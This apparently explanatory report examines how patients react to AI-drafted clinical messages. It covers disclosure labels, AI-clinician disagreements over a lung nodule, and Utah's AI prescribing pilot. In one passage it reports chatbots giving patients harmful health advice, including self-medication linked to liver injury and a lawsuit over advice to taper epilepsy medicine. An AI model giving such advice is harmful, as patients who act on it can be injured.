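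## Why some patients react badly to AI-made messages

Patients react separately to the wording of a reply and to any notice that AI helped write it. In experiments, people liked AI-written text slightly more than clinicians' text, but they liked a message less when they believed AI had written it. A clinic that asks patients only whether they were satisfied can't distinguish between these reactions.

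### Duke's test of text and label

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) separated the two reactions in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*. In late 2023 they surveyed members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. The 1,455 respondents read up to three imagined exchanges, about a refill, a drug's side effect and a scan that might show cancer.

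Physicians wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote others, which physicians edited minimally. The researchers then named AI, a human, or no one as the author, regardless of who had written the reply.

Participants rated their satisfaction 0.30 points higher on a five-point scale when AI had written the reply. They also felt more cared for, by 0.43 points. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed. But naming AI as the author lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with naming a human, and by 0.09 points compared with naming no author.

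These effects are small, and participants were satisfied with more than three quarters of the replies regardless of author or label. They were satisfied with 78% of the replies labeled as written by AI and 82% of those labeled as written by a human. By actual author, the figures were 85% for AI and 76% for physicians.

The researchers found no sign that the label's effect depended on who had written the text. If the two effects add up, an honestly labeled AI reply would score about 0.17 points higher than an honestly labeled physician's reply. But heavy editing could remove that advantage, because the patient may still get the unwelcome label with hardly any of the text that people liked. In the San Diego exchange about the sore elbow, the doctor kept one sentence of the draft, and the reply still carried the AI notice.

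Satisfaction is also a poor guide to medical quality. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, survey participants were consistently more satisfied with AI replies than with clinicians' replies. They were most satisfied with the AI's cardiology answers, but clinicians rated its endocrinology answers highest for information and empathy. A clinic therefore can't use patient satisfaction as evidence that its drafts are safe.

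### Adding a doctor's name to the label

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments, with 2,280 people, on whether patients accept an AI-written message once they know that a doctor has checked it. Participants read four short exchanges on a digital health platform, about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. Everyone saw the same advice, but the researchers attributed it to a physician, to AI, or to both together.

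In the first experiment, people rated advice as more reliable when they believed it came from a physician rather than an AI, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.28. Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who believed a physician wrote the advice would give the higher rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

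The label crediting both the physician and AI did no better than the one crediting AI alone. Advice credited to the physician alone was rated higher than the joint advice, by 0.29 for reliability and 0.26 for empathy. The second experiment, with 1,230 people representative of the UK population, produced the same pattern. Participants were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI was involved, with effect sizes of at least 0.31. The labels did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

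ChatGPT had written all of the advice and a physician had edited it, so only the joint label was accurate. People trusted advice with that label no more than advice with the AI label.

The joint label describes what a clinician gate does, so the experiments suggest that a clinic can't count on review to win patients' trust. A clinic has to justify the gate by its ability to stop errors and make sure that patients hear difficult news properly. Patients' lower willingness to follow advice is also a safety concern, because a reviewer's correction does no good if the notice makes the patient ignore it.

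Other studies are more encouraging about human oversight. As described earlier, Bracic and colleagues found that people were more likely to choose an AI diagnosis if a clinician was present. Learning that the AI outperformed specialists had a larger effect (32.5 percentage points). Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 US patients information labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Patients trusted the app more when the label covered oversight by their health care provider.

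This may be partly because participants in both studies saw several versions, which makes the presence or absence of a clinician stand out. Participants in the experiments by Reis and colleagues each saw only one kind of label, as a patient reading a portal message would. The kind of oversight also differed. A clinician in the room, or one's own provider, may be more reassuring than an unnamed doctor on a website. None of these experiments tested a message from the patient's own doctor, which is what most portal replies are.

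### Doctors who advertise their use of AI

Patients can react badly to the doctor as well as the message. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), 1,276 US adults each saw an invented advertisement for a family doctor. The advertisements were alike except that some mentioned that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. The table gives average ratings out of five.

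| | No mention of AI | AI for administration | AI for diagnosis | AI for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to book an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI lowered every rating, with effect sizes from 0.16 to 0.41. Even administrative use made the doctor seem less competent and less caring. The differences between the three uses could be due to chance, so a clinic can't assume that patients won't mind a notice about AI that did only administrative work.

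An advertisement is an odd place to mention a doctor's software, though, so participants may have wondered why the doctor was boasting about it. A patient who has known a doctor for ten years also has much better evidence of the doctor's competence than a line about AI.

### When the doctor looks at the AI's answer

Patients' trust also depends on what the AI does for the doctor and when. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In the first experiment, with 489 participants, the doctor used no AI, AI that highlighted features in images of the retina, or AI that also suggested a diagnosis. Highlighting alone did not reduce trust, but adding a suggested diagnosis lowered it from 5.28 without AI to 5.00 on a seven-point scale.

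In the second experiment, with 570 participants, the researchers also varied whether the doctor made an independent assessment before looking at the AI's output. The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales.

| What the doctor did | Trust in the decision | Feeling that the provider neglects what is unique about the patient | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used no AI | 5.17 | 2.93 | 5.54 |
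| Saw highlighted images from the start | 5.51 | 2.79 | 5.89 |
| Saw highlighted images after an independent assessment | 5.54 | 2.89 | 5.84 |
| Saw the AI's diagnosis from the start | 4.87 | 3.46 | 5.38 |
| Saw the AI's diagnosis after an independent assessment | 5.35 | 3.07 | 5.67 |

The only arrangement people trusted less than a doctor without AI was the one where the doctor saw the AI's diagnosis from the start. This is also the arrangement closest to a drafted reply, where the advice appears already written next to the patient's message. Having the reviewer choose a level of urgency before opening the draft could therefore catch errors and also reassure patients, if the clinic tells them about it.

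It might reassure them more than it should. In the trials of wrong advice described earlier, doctors sometimes switched from a correct answer to the AI's incorrect one even when they had formed their own opinion first. The participants were also mostly women, with an average age of about 25, whereas serious eye disease is more common in older people.

In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) compared trust in recommendations from doctors using AI, doctors using a simple risk calculator (an older tool), and doctors working alone. In mid-2024 they asked 1,185 US adults about six medical decisions, such as whether to have a lung biopsy. The odds that people trusted the recommendation were 41% lower when the doctor used AI than when the doctor used the calculator, and 35% higher when the doctor worked alone.

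People's intentions changed much less. Their odds of being likely to follow the recommendation were 16% lower with AI than with the calculator, and 12% lower with the doctor alone, though the second difference could be due to chance. For each decision, only about a fifth preferred the doctor to use AI. Some of the distrust may have come from the survey's definitions, which described AI as something that "cannot always explain the rules it used" and a calculator as something that easily can.

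It is therefore unclear how often distrust would lead patients to ignore good advice. Schaffernak and colleagues note that all their imagined patients had worrying results, so participants may have accepted treatment to be on the safe side. They suspect the effect would be larger for advice to do nothing. Doubting an AI-drafted "go to the emergency department now" is more dangerous than doubting "this can wait", because a patient who doubts the latter and phones the clinic has probably lost little. This is a good reason to put the emergency instruction first and keep anything about AI brief.

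### Three explanations for the distrust

#### Machines and what is unique about a person

Uniqueness neglect is the belief that a machine overlooks how a person differs from the average. Longoni and colleagues proposed it as a reason people resist medical AI, before AI-drafted replies existed. Reis and colleagues offered it as a possible explanation for the results of their label experiments but did not measure it.

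Schaffernak and colleagues measured this belief, called uniqueness neglect, by asking how far people agreed with statements such as "This medical provider would not take my unique circumstances into account." Agreement was highest when the doctor saw the AI's diagnosis from the start and lower when the doctor assessed the case first. This supports the idea that the belief causes distrust but doesn't prove it, because participants rated both after reading the same scenario. Someone who disliked the whole arrangement might have rated it poorly on every question. In the first experiment, the effect on uniqueness neglect was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers included people who had misremembered how the doctor used AI.

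People rarely raised personalization when they could write freely. In the survey by Rossi and colleagues, only 25 of 1,172 comments about AI were mainly about personalization, compared with 37 of 1,176 comments about risk calculators. General distrust of AI came up four times as often as personalization.

The belief can also be mistaken. The Dutch drafting tool, for example, gave its model the patient's allergies, medicines and future appointments. People can suspect human doctors of the same neglect. According to Bracic and colleagues, earlier research by Frank and colleagues found patients were more likely to prefer an AI's diagnosis when they believed clinicians would not consider what was unique about them.

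#### Doubts about the doctor

Patients may think that a doctor who uses AI is less competent or will stop thinking independently. In the advertisement experiment, participants rated a doctor who used AI as less competent, but the experiment didn't test why. In the eye-doctor experiments, many participants wrote that they feared doctors would rely on the AI too much.

The nearest thing to a test of this fear is changing the order of the doctor's work. Trust rose by almost half a point when the doctor assessed the patient independently before seeing the AI's diagnosis, although the AI did the same job. A simple dislike of machines doesn't easily explain that rise.

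Reis and colleagues call the lower ratings in their experiments an anti-AI bias. The label is fair in that people judged identical advice differently. But patients usually can't check medical advice, so its source is one of the few clues they have to its quality. It is also reasonable for them to fear that clinicians will rely too much on AI, because the physicians in Biro's simulation missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts.

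#### Loss of personal attention

Patients may take a reply as a sign that somebody has thought about them, and may lose that feeling when they learn that a machine wrote it. Reis and colleagues suggest that people may find AI "dehumanizing", and their participants rated the same words as less empathic when they believed AI was involved. In the Duke survey, however, AI's text made people feel more cared for, so people can evidently find the wording kind even if they don't see AI as kind.

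None of these experiments varied how much attention the doctor gave. Researchers could give everyone the same AI-drafted reply, tell some patients that the doctor had spent ten minutes on their case and others ten seconds, and compare the ratings. If the longer time removed the penalty, patients would be objecting more to losing the doctor's attention than to the AI.

### American opinion in 2026

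The Pew Research Center, a polling organization, asked 3,488 US adults about AI in health care in June 2026 and published the results in two parts. In the first, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026), 72% said it was extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about using AI in their care. About 80% wanted to know if AI explained their lab results or made a diagnosis, 64% if it ordered refills and 56% if it scheduled appointments. Most (63%) wanted more say over whether their provider used AI.

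The October part, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), reports that 60% of people were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment in their own care, while 30% were comfortable. People were far more open to some other uses. For translation, 52% would accept AI if a human did the final review, and another 26% would accept it without one. According to Pasquini's web version of the report, 47% expected AI to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, while 10% expected AI to improve it.

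These answers seem to conflict with the label experiments, where a doctor's involvement did not increase trust. People may treat human review as the minimum, so they might give a clinic little credit for having it and still be angry to learn that it was missing. Pew asked about review directly, while the experiments measured how people judged a message.

Patients' attitudes toward AI haven't clearly improved, although Cavalier and colleagues thought patients might get used to AI-written messages. In a poll for Ohio State University's medical center, the share of Americans open to AI in their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, according to HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026). In the Pew surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to worsen patients' health rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026. Among people aged 65 and over, who need the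 most care, more expected AI to improve patients' health than to worsen it.

Nevertheless, 32% of adults in a March 2026 poll by the health policy organization KFF had asked AI about their health in the past year, according to *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026). Control may explain some of the difference in attitude, since choosing to consult a chatbot is different from learning that one's doctor used one.

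### Imagined patients and real ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people imagining a situation. Most of the Duke participants were real patients, but they were reading about somebody else's refill or scan. Pew's respondents had little experience to draw on, since only 16% said a provider had used AI in their care and 46% weren't sure. Research on drafted replies has a similar gap. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that most of its 35 studies of such replies used simulated messages or messages stripped of identifying details.

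Experiments may exaggerate the effect of a notice because they draw people's attention to it. Even so, 10% of those who finished the second label experiment couldn't correctly name the source of the advice when asked at the end, and the researchers excluded them. Real patients who want to know whether their elbow needs an x-ray may never read a notice in the last line.

Real patients could also react more strongly than participants in the experiments. A person with a possible tumor has much more at stake than a paid participant imagining one, and may feel betrayed to learn that a trusted doctor's kind words came from software. But that trust could also lead the patient to accept the doctor's use of AI without worrying. The experiments can't show how trust affects the reaction, because they used unfamiliar or unnamed doctors.

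The limited evidence from real care is fairly reassuring. Patients' attitudes toward AI improved in the Boston study at Beth Israel Deaconess, and patients at Included Health rated their experience about the same with the AI assistant as without it. However, these patients knew they were using an AI, and the Boston patients had volunteered for an AI study. Neither study shows how patients react to a notice of AI use at the end of a doctor's message.

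A health system could test how the wording of its notice affects patient satisfaction by randomly assigning truthful versions to real replies and surveying patients afterward. Detecting the four-point difference seen at Duke, between 78% and 82%, would take about 1,560 answers for each version. Recording whether patients followed the advice, for example by booking the recommended blood test, would be even more useful.

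### Telling patients even if they like it less

Cavalier and colleagues argue that clinics should disclose AI use even though disclosure lowers patients' satisfaction. Patients have a right to information relevant to their care, including the source of the advice they receive. Clinicians already have more knowledge and power than patients, and hiding the AI would widen that gap.

The fall in satisfaction is an argument for disclosure because it shows that patients care who writes their messages. A clinic that leaves out the notice to protect its ratings is benefiting from a belief that it knows may be false.

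The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, whose view Cavalier and colleagues discuss, doubts that a bare notice of AI use means much to patients, while a full technical explanation could overwhelm them. These are stronger objections to disclosure than lower ratings, but they are better reasons to write a useful notice than to omit one.

According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*, members of UC San Diego Health's AI committee raised the other objection to disclosure, that clinicians already use documentation shortcuts without telling anyone and that mentioning AI might cause concern. Comparing AI to these shortcuts is reasonable if it only tidies up a doctor's sentences, but much less so if it suggests an x-ray, because a standard template doesn't propose care for a particular patient. The committee decided in favor of disclosure. *A Call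 for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications* (2025) reports that hundreds of institutions have since adopted the same tool without clear guidelines on what to tell patients.

Telling patients that AI was used could still harm those who reject sound advice as a result. A clinic can reduce that risk by explaining the advice and making it easy to ask a human about it. Cavalier and colleagues think letting each patient choose whether to receive these notices is ethically reasonable but hard to do in practice. A setting in the portal might work for routine messages.

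### Choosing the wording

No study has compared all four options below on real messages, so the choice depends partly on the experiments and partly on what each option would lead a patient to believe.

#### No notice

Participants in the Duke study were about as satisfied with unlabeled messages as with messages labeled as written by a human. One of the researchers, Anand Chowdhury, suggests in Healio's *Reassuring findings show that patients are open to AI-drafted messages* (2025) that patients may assume a human is involved unless they learn otherwise. If so, leaving out the label has much the same effect as telling patients that a person wrote the message.

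This option avoids the small loss of satisfaction, and California law allows it after a proper review. But patients may find out later, perhaps from a news story about their hospital, and wonder about every message they have received. The experiments didn't measure the effect of such a discovery.

#### A general notice

A clinic could state on its portal that it sometimes uses AI to write messages, or add "AI helped to write this message" to each one. A portal statement is easy to add, but many patients will never see it, and those who do can't tell whether AI helped to write the message they are reading. A line in each message is better, but patients still can't tell whether a clinician checked the advice.

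When a message goes out without review, such as an automatic list of emergency signs, its notice should say that AI wrote it and explain how to reach a person. The notice should not mention a doctor, because that would suggest a doctor had reviewed the message.

#### A notice naming the reviewer

UC San Diego tells patients in a notice that part of the message was "generated automatically" and that a named physician "reviewed and edited" it, so patients know whom to ask if they have questions. The label experiments suggest that this notice won't remove the distrust, but it is more informative than a general one.

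Duke asked its participants to rank five possible notices. The most popular, with 33% of first choices, was also the shortest: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Duke decided to adopt it. Patients may like it because it plays down the AI's role. It would be inaccurate if Dr. T. had approved an AI draft unchanged, and "automated tools" is vague enough to include a spelling checker. A clinic that selects its notice only by popularity may choose the least informative one.

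The notice on an AI-drafted message should match what the clinician did. Software that keeps the original draft can detect whether the doctor changed it, and leave out "edited" if not. Whether the doctor read the draft is harder to know, but a clinic can at least prevent the software from adding "reviewed" to a 103-word message that the doctor approved after five seconds. "AI drafted this message, and Dr. Lee checked it before sending" is short and clear, but it is honest only if Dr. Lee had time to check.

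#### The clinician's own explanation

A clinician can explain how they used the AI and why they agree or disagree with it. Some participants in *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, who looked at prototype labels for medical AI, expected their clinicians to go through the information with them in person. One participant in the eye-doctor experiments would have had more trust if the doctor had explained the AI in detail, especially its benefits.

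The explanation should cover what patients care about. Zhu and colleagues found that people were 14 to 19 percent more likely to trust a smartwatch app when given information about any one of these: its performance, regulatory approval, a provider's oversight or the AI's added value. Details about data privacy and safety procedures mattered less. Portal messages are different, but a doctor could reasonably start with what the tool is for and who checks it.

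In an individual message, a doctor might write, "I read your question and your last two blood tests before looking at the AI's draft. I lowered the dose it suggested because your kidneys clear this drug slowly." This addresses both the worry that the doctor relied too much on the AI and the worry that the AI overlooked what is different about the patient. It also gives the patient a reason to follow the advice. No one has tested whether such a message raises trust, though the eye-doctor experiments suggest it might.

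If each personal explanation takes 20 seconds, adding them to 100 replies would take the clinic about 33 minutes, more than most drafting tools save. A clinic could explain its use of AI once, at a visit, then use the short notice for routine replies and keep personal explanations for new diagnoses and changes in treatment. The doctor has to write the personal explanation, because one drafted by a model could describe a check that the doctor didn't make.

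## What to do when patients see that the AI and the clinician disagree

A notice that AI helped prepare a message doesn't tell the patient whether the clinician agreed with the AI. Suppose an AI flags a spot on a lung scan as suspicious and the radiologist decides it is probably harmless. The radiologist can leave out the AI's finding, record it in a report the patient can read, or explain the disagreement to the patient. The finding can easily reach the patient without an explanation, because software may add it to the report automatically and US patients usually see reports as soon as they are final.

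### A radiologist who wants less testing than the AI

Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, tested how people react when the AI and the clinician disagree. In April and May 2024 they asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a CT scan to screen for lung cancer. Each person read one of four randomly assigned versions of the results, presented in a report and a transcript of a follow-up conversation. The researchers then asked whether they would rather repeat the CT scan in six months or have a PET-CT immediately. A PET-CT uses a radioactive tracer to help show whether a growth is likely to be cancer.

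In every version, the scan showed a nodule, a small round spot in the lung. The reports gave the chance of cancer as 1–2% for a 7 mm nodule and 5–15% for a 9 mm one.

| | Radiologist alone | AI agreed | AI recommended less testing | AI recommended more testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's measurement | 7 mm | 7 mm | 9 mm | 7 mm |
| AI's measurement | none | 7 mm | 7 mm | 9 mm |
| Radiologist's advice | CT in six months | CT in six months | PET-CT now | CT in six months |
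| Agreement with the radiologist's advice (out of 6) | 4.57 | 4.55 | 4.63 | 4.01 |
| Rating of the radiologist (out of 10) | 7.45 | 7.55 | 7.58 | 6.82 |
| Chose an immediate PET-CT | 37.0% | 36.7% | 64.5% | 52.1% |

The first and last columns are the most useful comparison for a clinic. The radiologist found the same thing and gave the same advice in both, so the difference shows the effect of letting patients see the overruled finding. Their confidence in the radiologist fell, and the share who wanted the immediate scan rose by 15 percentage points. Having the AI agree with the radiologist didn't raise confidence.

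People who generally want as much medical care as possible, about 40% of the sample, reacted most strongly. Compared with people in the middle, they agreed 0.47 points less with a radiologist who wanted less testing than the AI, and 0.82 points more with one who wanted more. People who prefer to avoid treatment agreed less with a radiologist who wanted more testing than the AI, but they didn't agree significantly more with one who wanted less. Madanay and colleagues suggest that this group may have assumed the AI was more accurate, or that the mention of cancer made them more willing to have tests.

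The participants weren't real screening patients, who are mostly current or former heavy smokers and might find it even harder to ignore a warning. They also didn't know how accurate the AI or the radiologist was. The researchers didn't compare ways of explaining the disagreement, so a good explanation might prevent some of the loss of confidence.

### The chatbots a clinic doesn't control

Clinician review controls only what patients see from the clinic's own AI. In a June survey reported in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 51% of US adults said they use AI chatbots. Of those users, 50% have asked a chatbot what is causing their symptoms, 42% have used one to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis and 39% to understand lab results. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that each of these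 groups makes up between a fifth and a quarter of all US adults. Even if a radiologist leaves the AI's finding out of a report, the patient may give the report to a chatbot and get a more alarming answer.

Some patients learn that they have cancer from a chatbot before a doctor tells them. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* (Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues, 2026) reports an oncologist's interviews with 20 patients at a clinic in Türkiye. One woman didn't understand the medical terms in her biopsy report, so she uploaded it to a chatbot and learned from its answer that she had breast cancer. She made an appointment with her doctor only after that. Another patient stayed awake until morning after reading a chatbot's response, and calmed down when her doctor explained her situation.

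Patients can also act on a chatbot's advice before any clinician hears about it. *患者自带AI诊断进诊室，医生为何先叹气？*, a Chinese news report by 吕, 林 and 陈 (2026), describes a man in his thirties who felt tired, lost his appetite and had dark urine. He bought medicines based on an AI's answer. Two weeks after his symptoms began, he was in an emergency department with liver enzymes more than ten times the normal limit. The doctor thought the medicines could have harmed his liver. Tanatarova reports that the family of a Seattle woman who died after tapering off her epilepsy medicine sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice.

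### How doctors respond when patients bring AI advice

Clinicians can't count on patients to mention what a chatbot told them. *Generative AI use before medical visits* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,044 Polish adults, recruited mainly through Instagram. Of the 519 who had used AI before a medical visit, 82.5% said they hadn't told the doctor. Most of those said they feared a bad reaction, and many said they didn't want to undermine the doctor's authority. The survey didn't confirm that each visit took place, so some people may have had no chance to tell anyone. By contrast, 69.7% of 1,333 people in a Chinese survey said they took AI advice to their doctor, according to 经济观察报's *先问AI再看医生* (2026).

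The fear of a bad reaction seems to be exaggerated. Kirchberger (2026), in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, asked 524 US adults how their doctor had reacted when they discussed AI information about symptoms:

- 58.2% described a collaborative response, such as offering to review the information together.
- 24.4% described a neutral one.
- 5.7% said the doctor was dismissive.
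- 2.7% said the doctor was defensive.

The rest chose none of these. The figures cover everyone surveyed, and Kirchberger reports no question to screen out people who had never had such a conversation, so some answers may be guesses.

Doctors describe their own reactions similarly. In a Fudan University survey of 75 Chinese physicians, 48% said that when the AI's view differed from theirs, they discussed the AI's answer further with the patient. Another 20% said they explained the difference in detail, and only two doctors (2.67%) said they rejected the AI's answer outright. But one man with stomach cancer told Alemdar and colleagues that his doctor threw the paper down in front of him and said that ChatGPT should examine him.

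Responding well to these disagreements takes time. In *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, Almalki and AlMubarak (2026) surveyed 393 physicians in Saudi Arabia. Two thirds had seen patients who brought information from AI, and most of those physicians reported longer consultations and challenges to their decisions.

### What patients do when the two conflict

Patients usually look for another human opinion instead of following the AI. Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 people in China, most of them under 26, for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*. When the AI and the doctor disagreed on a minor point, they typically asked questions or saw another doctor.

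One patient had a painful flare-up of gum disease, and the dentist recommended pulling the tooth. The patient was afraid of an extraction and had read in a chatbot's answer that rinsing out the area might help, so they asked whether they could try that first. The dentist agreed.

Another patient had radiating pain that the AI said could be shingles. The first doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. A second doctor confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, and nobody found a problem in the breast. The patient trusted the first doctor less afterward, although ruling out a breast problem may have been reasonable.

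Information from an AI can also be true in general but wrong for the patient. 吕 and colleagues describe a family who insisted that a surgeon remove at least 30 lymph nodes during an operation for stomach cancer. Some research links removing more nodes with better outcomes, but the right number depends on the stage of the cancer, and a surgeon may not find 30 nodes in a patient with early disease. The surgeon needed to explain why the research didn't determine the right number for this patient, which is more persuasive than saying that the AI was wrong.

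Disagreements also lead patients to seek more care. In the Polish survey, 49.5% of people who used AI for health had questioned a doctor's diagnosis or advice afterward. Of those to whom the question applied, 66.6% had asked for more tests or a second opinion. In focus groups for *Children and adolescents‘ views on artificial intelligence in pediatric healthcare*, young people wanted a third opinion or further testing when an AI and a clinician disagreed.

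Patients may be more cautious when the AI recommends treatment. *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness* reports how men whose doctors were monitoring their prostate cancer without treating it would respond if an AI recommended starting treatment. Most would consider the recommendation, but none would fully accept it. They were more likely to ask a doctor or do their own research first.

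### Whether to show an overruled finding

Respect for patients' autonomy is one reason to show the finding. If an immediate scan and a six-month wait are both medically reasonable, a radiologist who presents only one has made a choice the patient might have made differently. Pew found that 81% of adults want to know if AI analyzes their scans. They may not want to read every finding a doctor rejected, but someone who knows AI was used may reasonably ask what it found.

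Showing the finding also gives the patient a chance to catch a clinician's mistake. Clinicians sometimes overrule good advice, and a patient may know something that would change the assessment, such as that an old scan at another hospital showed the same nodule. But patients have little basis for judging whether the AI or the clinician measured a nodule correctly. Participants in the lung experiment had no information about accuracy, and many still moved toward the AI's recommendation.

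The main argument against showing patients AI findings that the clinician overruled is that many will be false alarms. Patients may worry for months and have tests that lead to unnecessary biopsies. A radiologist's report with two conflicting recommendations also leaves a frightened patient to decide between them.

Disclosure could also affect the clinician's decision. Madanay and colleagues expect some clinicians to agree with the AI, or recommend even more testing, to avoid upsetting patients or being sued. In their experiment, radiologists who agreed with the AI were rated 7.55, and those who recommended less testing were rated 6.82. If a clinic always shows patients the AI's finding, its radiologists have a personal reason to accept false alarms, which would weaken their review.

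A sensible policy would depend on why the clinician overruled the AI:

- If the AI made a factual mistake that the clinician can prove, such as listing a medicine the patient has never taken, leave it out of the message and report. Keep it in the software's log so that the clinic can count such errors.
- If the AI's finding is more serious and the disagreement is a matter of judgment, have a second clinician look at it first. If the disagreement remains and could change what the patient wants to do, explain it.
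- If the AI's finding is less serious, explain it when the clinician is recommending something risky or unpleasant, such as a biopsy. A patient who prefers to avoid treatment has as much reason to hear about the disagreement as one who wants every test.

If a clinician overrules an AI finding, the clinic shouldn't include that finding in the patient's report without an explanation. The clinic should also answer honestly if a patient asks what the AI found, even when the finding was a plain mistake. No one has tested this policy.

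### One nodule under two policies

Suppose 1,000 patients each have a nodule that the AI measures at 9 mm and the radiologist at 7 mm. The radiologist recommends another CT scan in six months. The clinic's policy could be either to leave out the AI's finding or to show patients both recommendations without explaining the difference.

The table assumes that real patients would choose as the participants in the experiment did, that doctors would order every PET-CT that patients wanted, and that the patients who wanted one had the same risk of cancer as the others. For the chance of cancer, it uses the middle of each range, which is 1.5% if the radiologist is right and 10% if the AI is right.

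| | Finding left out | Finding shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate PET-CTs | 370 | 521 | 151 |
| Patients scanned who have cancer, if the radiologist is right | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Patients scanned who have cancer, if the AI is right | 37 | 52 | 15 |

If the radiologist is always right, showing the finding leads to about 67 extra scans for each additional patient with cancer who is scanned early. The figure falls to about 31 if the AI is right in one disagreement out of five, and to ten if the AI is always right. Even these figures overstate the benefit of the extra scans, because a PET-CT can easily miss cancer in such a small nodule.

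A clinic can better estimate how often its AI is right by checking what happened to patients after clinicians overruled the AI's findings. For example, if many of the nodules that radiologists dismissed have grown by the six-month scan, the radiologists are overruling the AI too often.

The disagreement is a reason to measure the nodule again, and neither policy makes good use of it. A second radiologist can do that in a few minutes, ideally without knowing which measurement came from the AI. If the second radiologist also gets 9 mm, the clinic can change its advice before the patient hears anything. If the result is 7 mm, the clinic can explain the disagreement and its reasons for waiting.

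If possible, a clinician should discuss the disagreement with the patient by phone or in person before the report reaches the portal. It helps to ask whether the patient has already consulted a chatbot and what they told it, since people often leave out important details. *Where Evidence‐Based Medicine Meets AI* recommends acknowledging the patient's initiative before correcting any misunderstanding. The clinician could say, "I'm glad you looked into it. What did it say, and what worried you most?" This would acknowledge the initiative and help bring out any misunderstanding without making the patient defend the chatbot.

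For the nodule, the clinician could say the following, provided that every statement in it is true, including the reason for the AI's larger measurement:

"Your scan shows a small spot in your left lung. A colleague and I measured it separately, and we both got 7 millimeters. Our AI software measured it at 9 and suggested another type of scan now. We think the software included a blood vessel beside the spot. About one or two in every 100 spots like yours turn out to be cancer, so I recommend repeating the scan in six months to see whether it has grown. If waiting that long would worry you, we can talk about doing it sooner. Have you had a chest scan anywhere else that we could compare this with?"

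## How review is reduced as evidence builds up

Disagreements between an AI and the clinicians who check it are also evidence of how well the AI works. If clinicians check thousands of its outputs and rarely find a serious mistake, a clinic has good reason to check fewer. Utah is testing this publicly in pilots that set out in advance when an AI can prescribe before a physician reviews the prescription.

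### Utah's waivers

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office and the agency that regulates a field can together suspend a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, and can extend that period. In the prescribing pilots, the state's licensing division agrees not to enforce certain rules that reserve prescribing for licensed people, as long as the company follows an agreed safety plan. Federal law still applies, including the rules on medical devices, and patients can still sue.

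The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms for the first pilot. Doctronic, a health technology company, signed it in October 2025, and the state announced the service in January 2026. The company's AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a new drug or change a dose.

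The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and allergies. The software looks up the prescription in a national dispensing database. If the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, or the case is complicated, a physician takes over. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

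### The drugs Doctronic can renew

The pilot covers about 190 common drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists four exclusions: controlled substances, injectable drugs, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and short courses of antibiotics. These exclusions protect patients even if a reviewer is careless, because the AI is not allowed to renew excluded drugs such as opioids.

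The laboratory exclusion is less strict than it sounds. The list in the agreement includes the diabetes drug metformin, although the office's memo describes a kidney test as relevant to it. The list originally included flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and the headache drug butalbital, but both have since been removed. For some blood thinners, the office proposed that the AI ask about signs of bleeding before every refill and that the patient see a physician after about 90 days.

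The AI has access to records of which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but usually not to the patient's chart, so it may miss a new kidney disease unless the patient mentions it. The office acknowledges that such information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's drugs mostly treat. It still recommended encouraging patients to share their records rather than requiring it. A strict requirement could shut out some of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

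### How each pilot counts its cases

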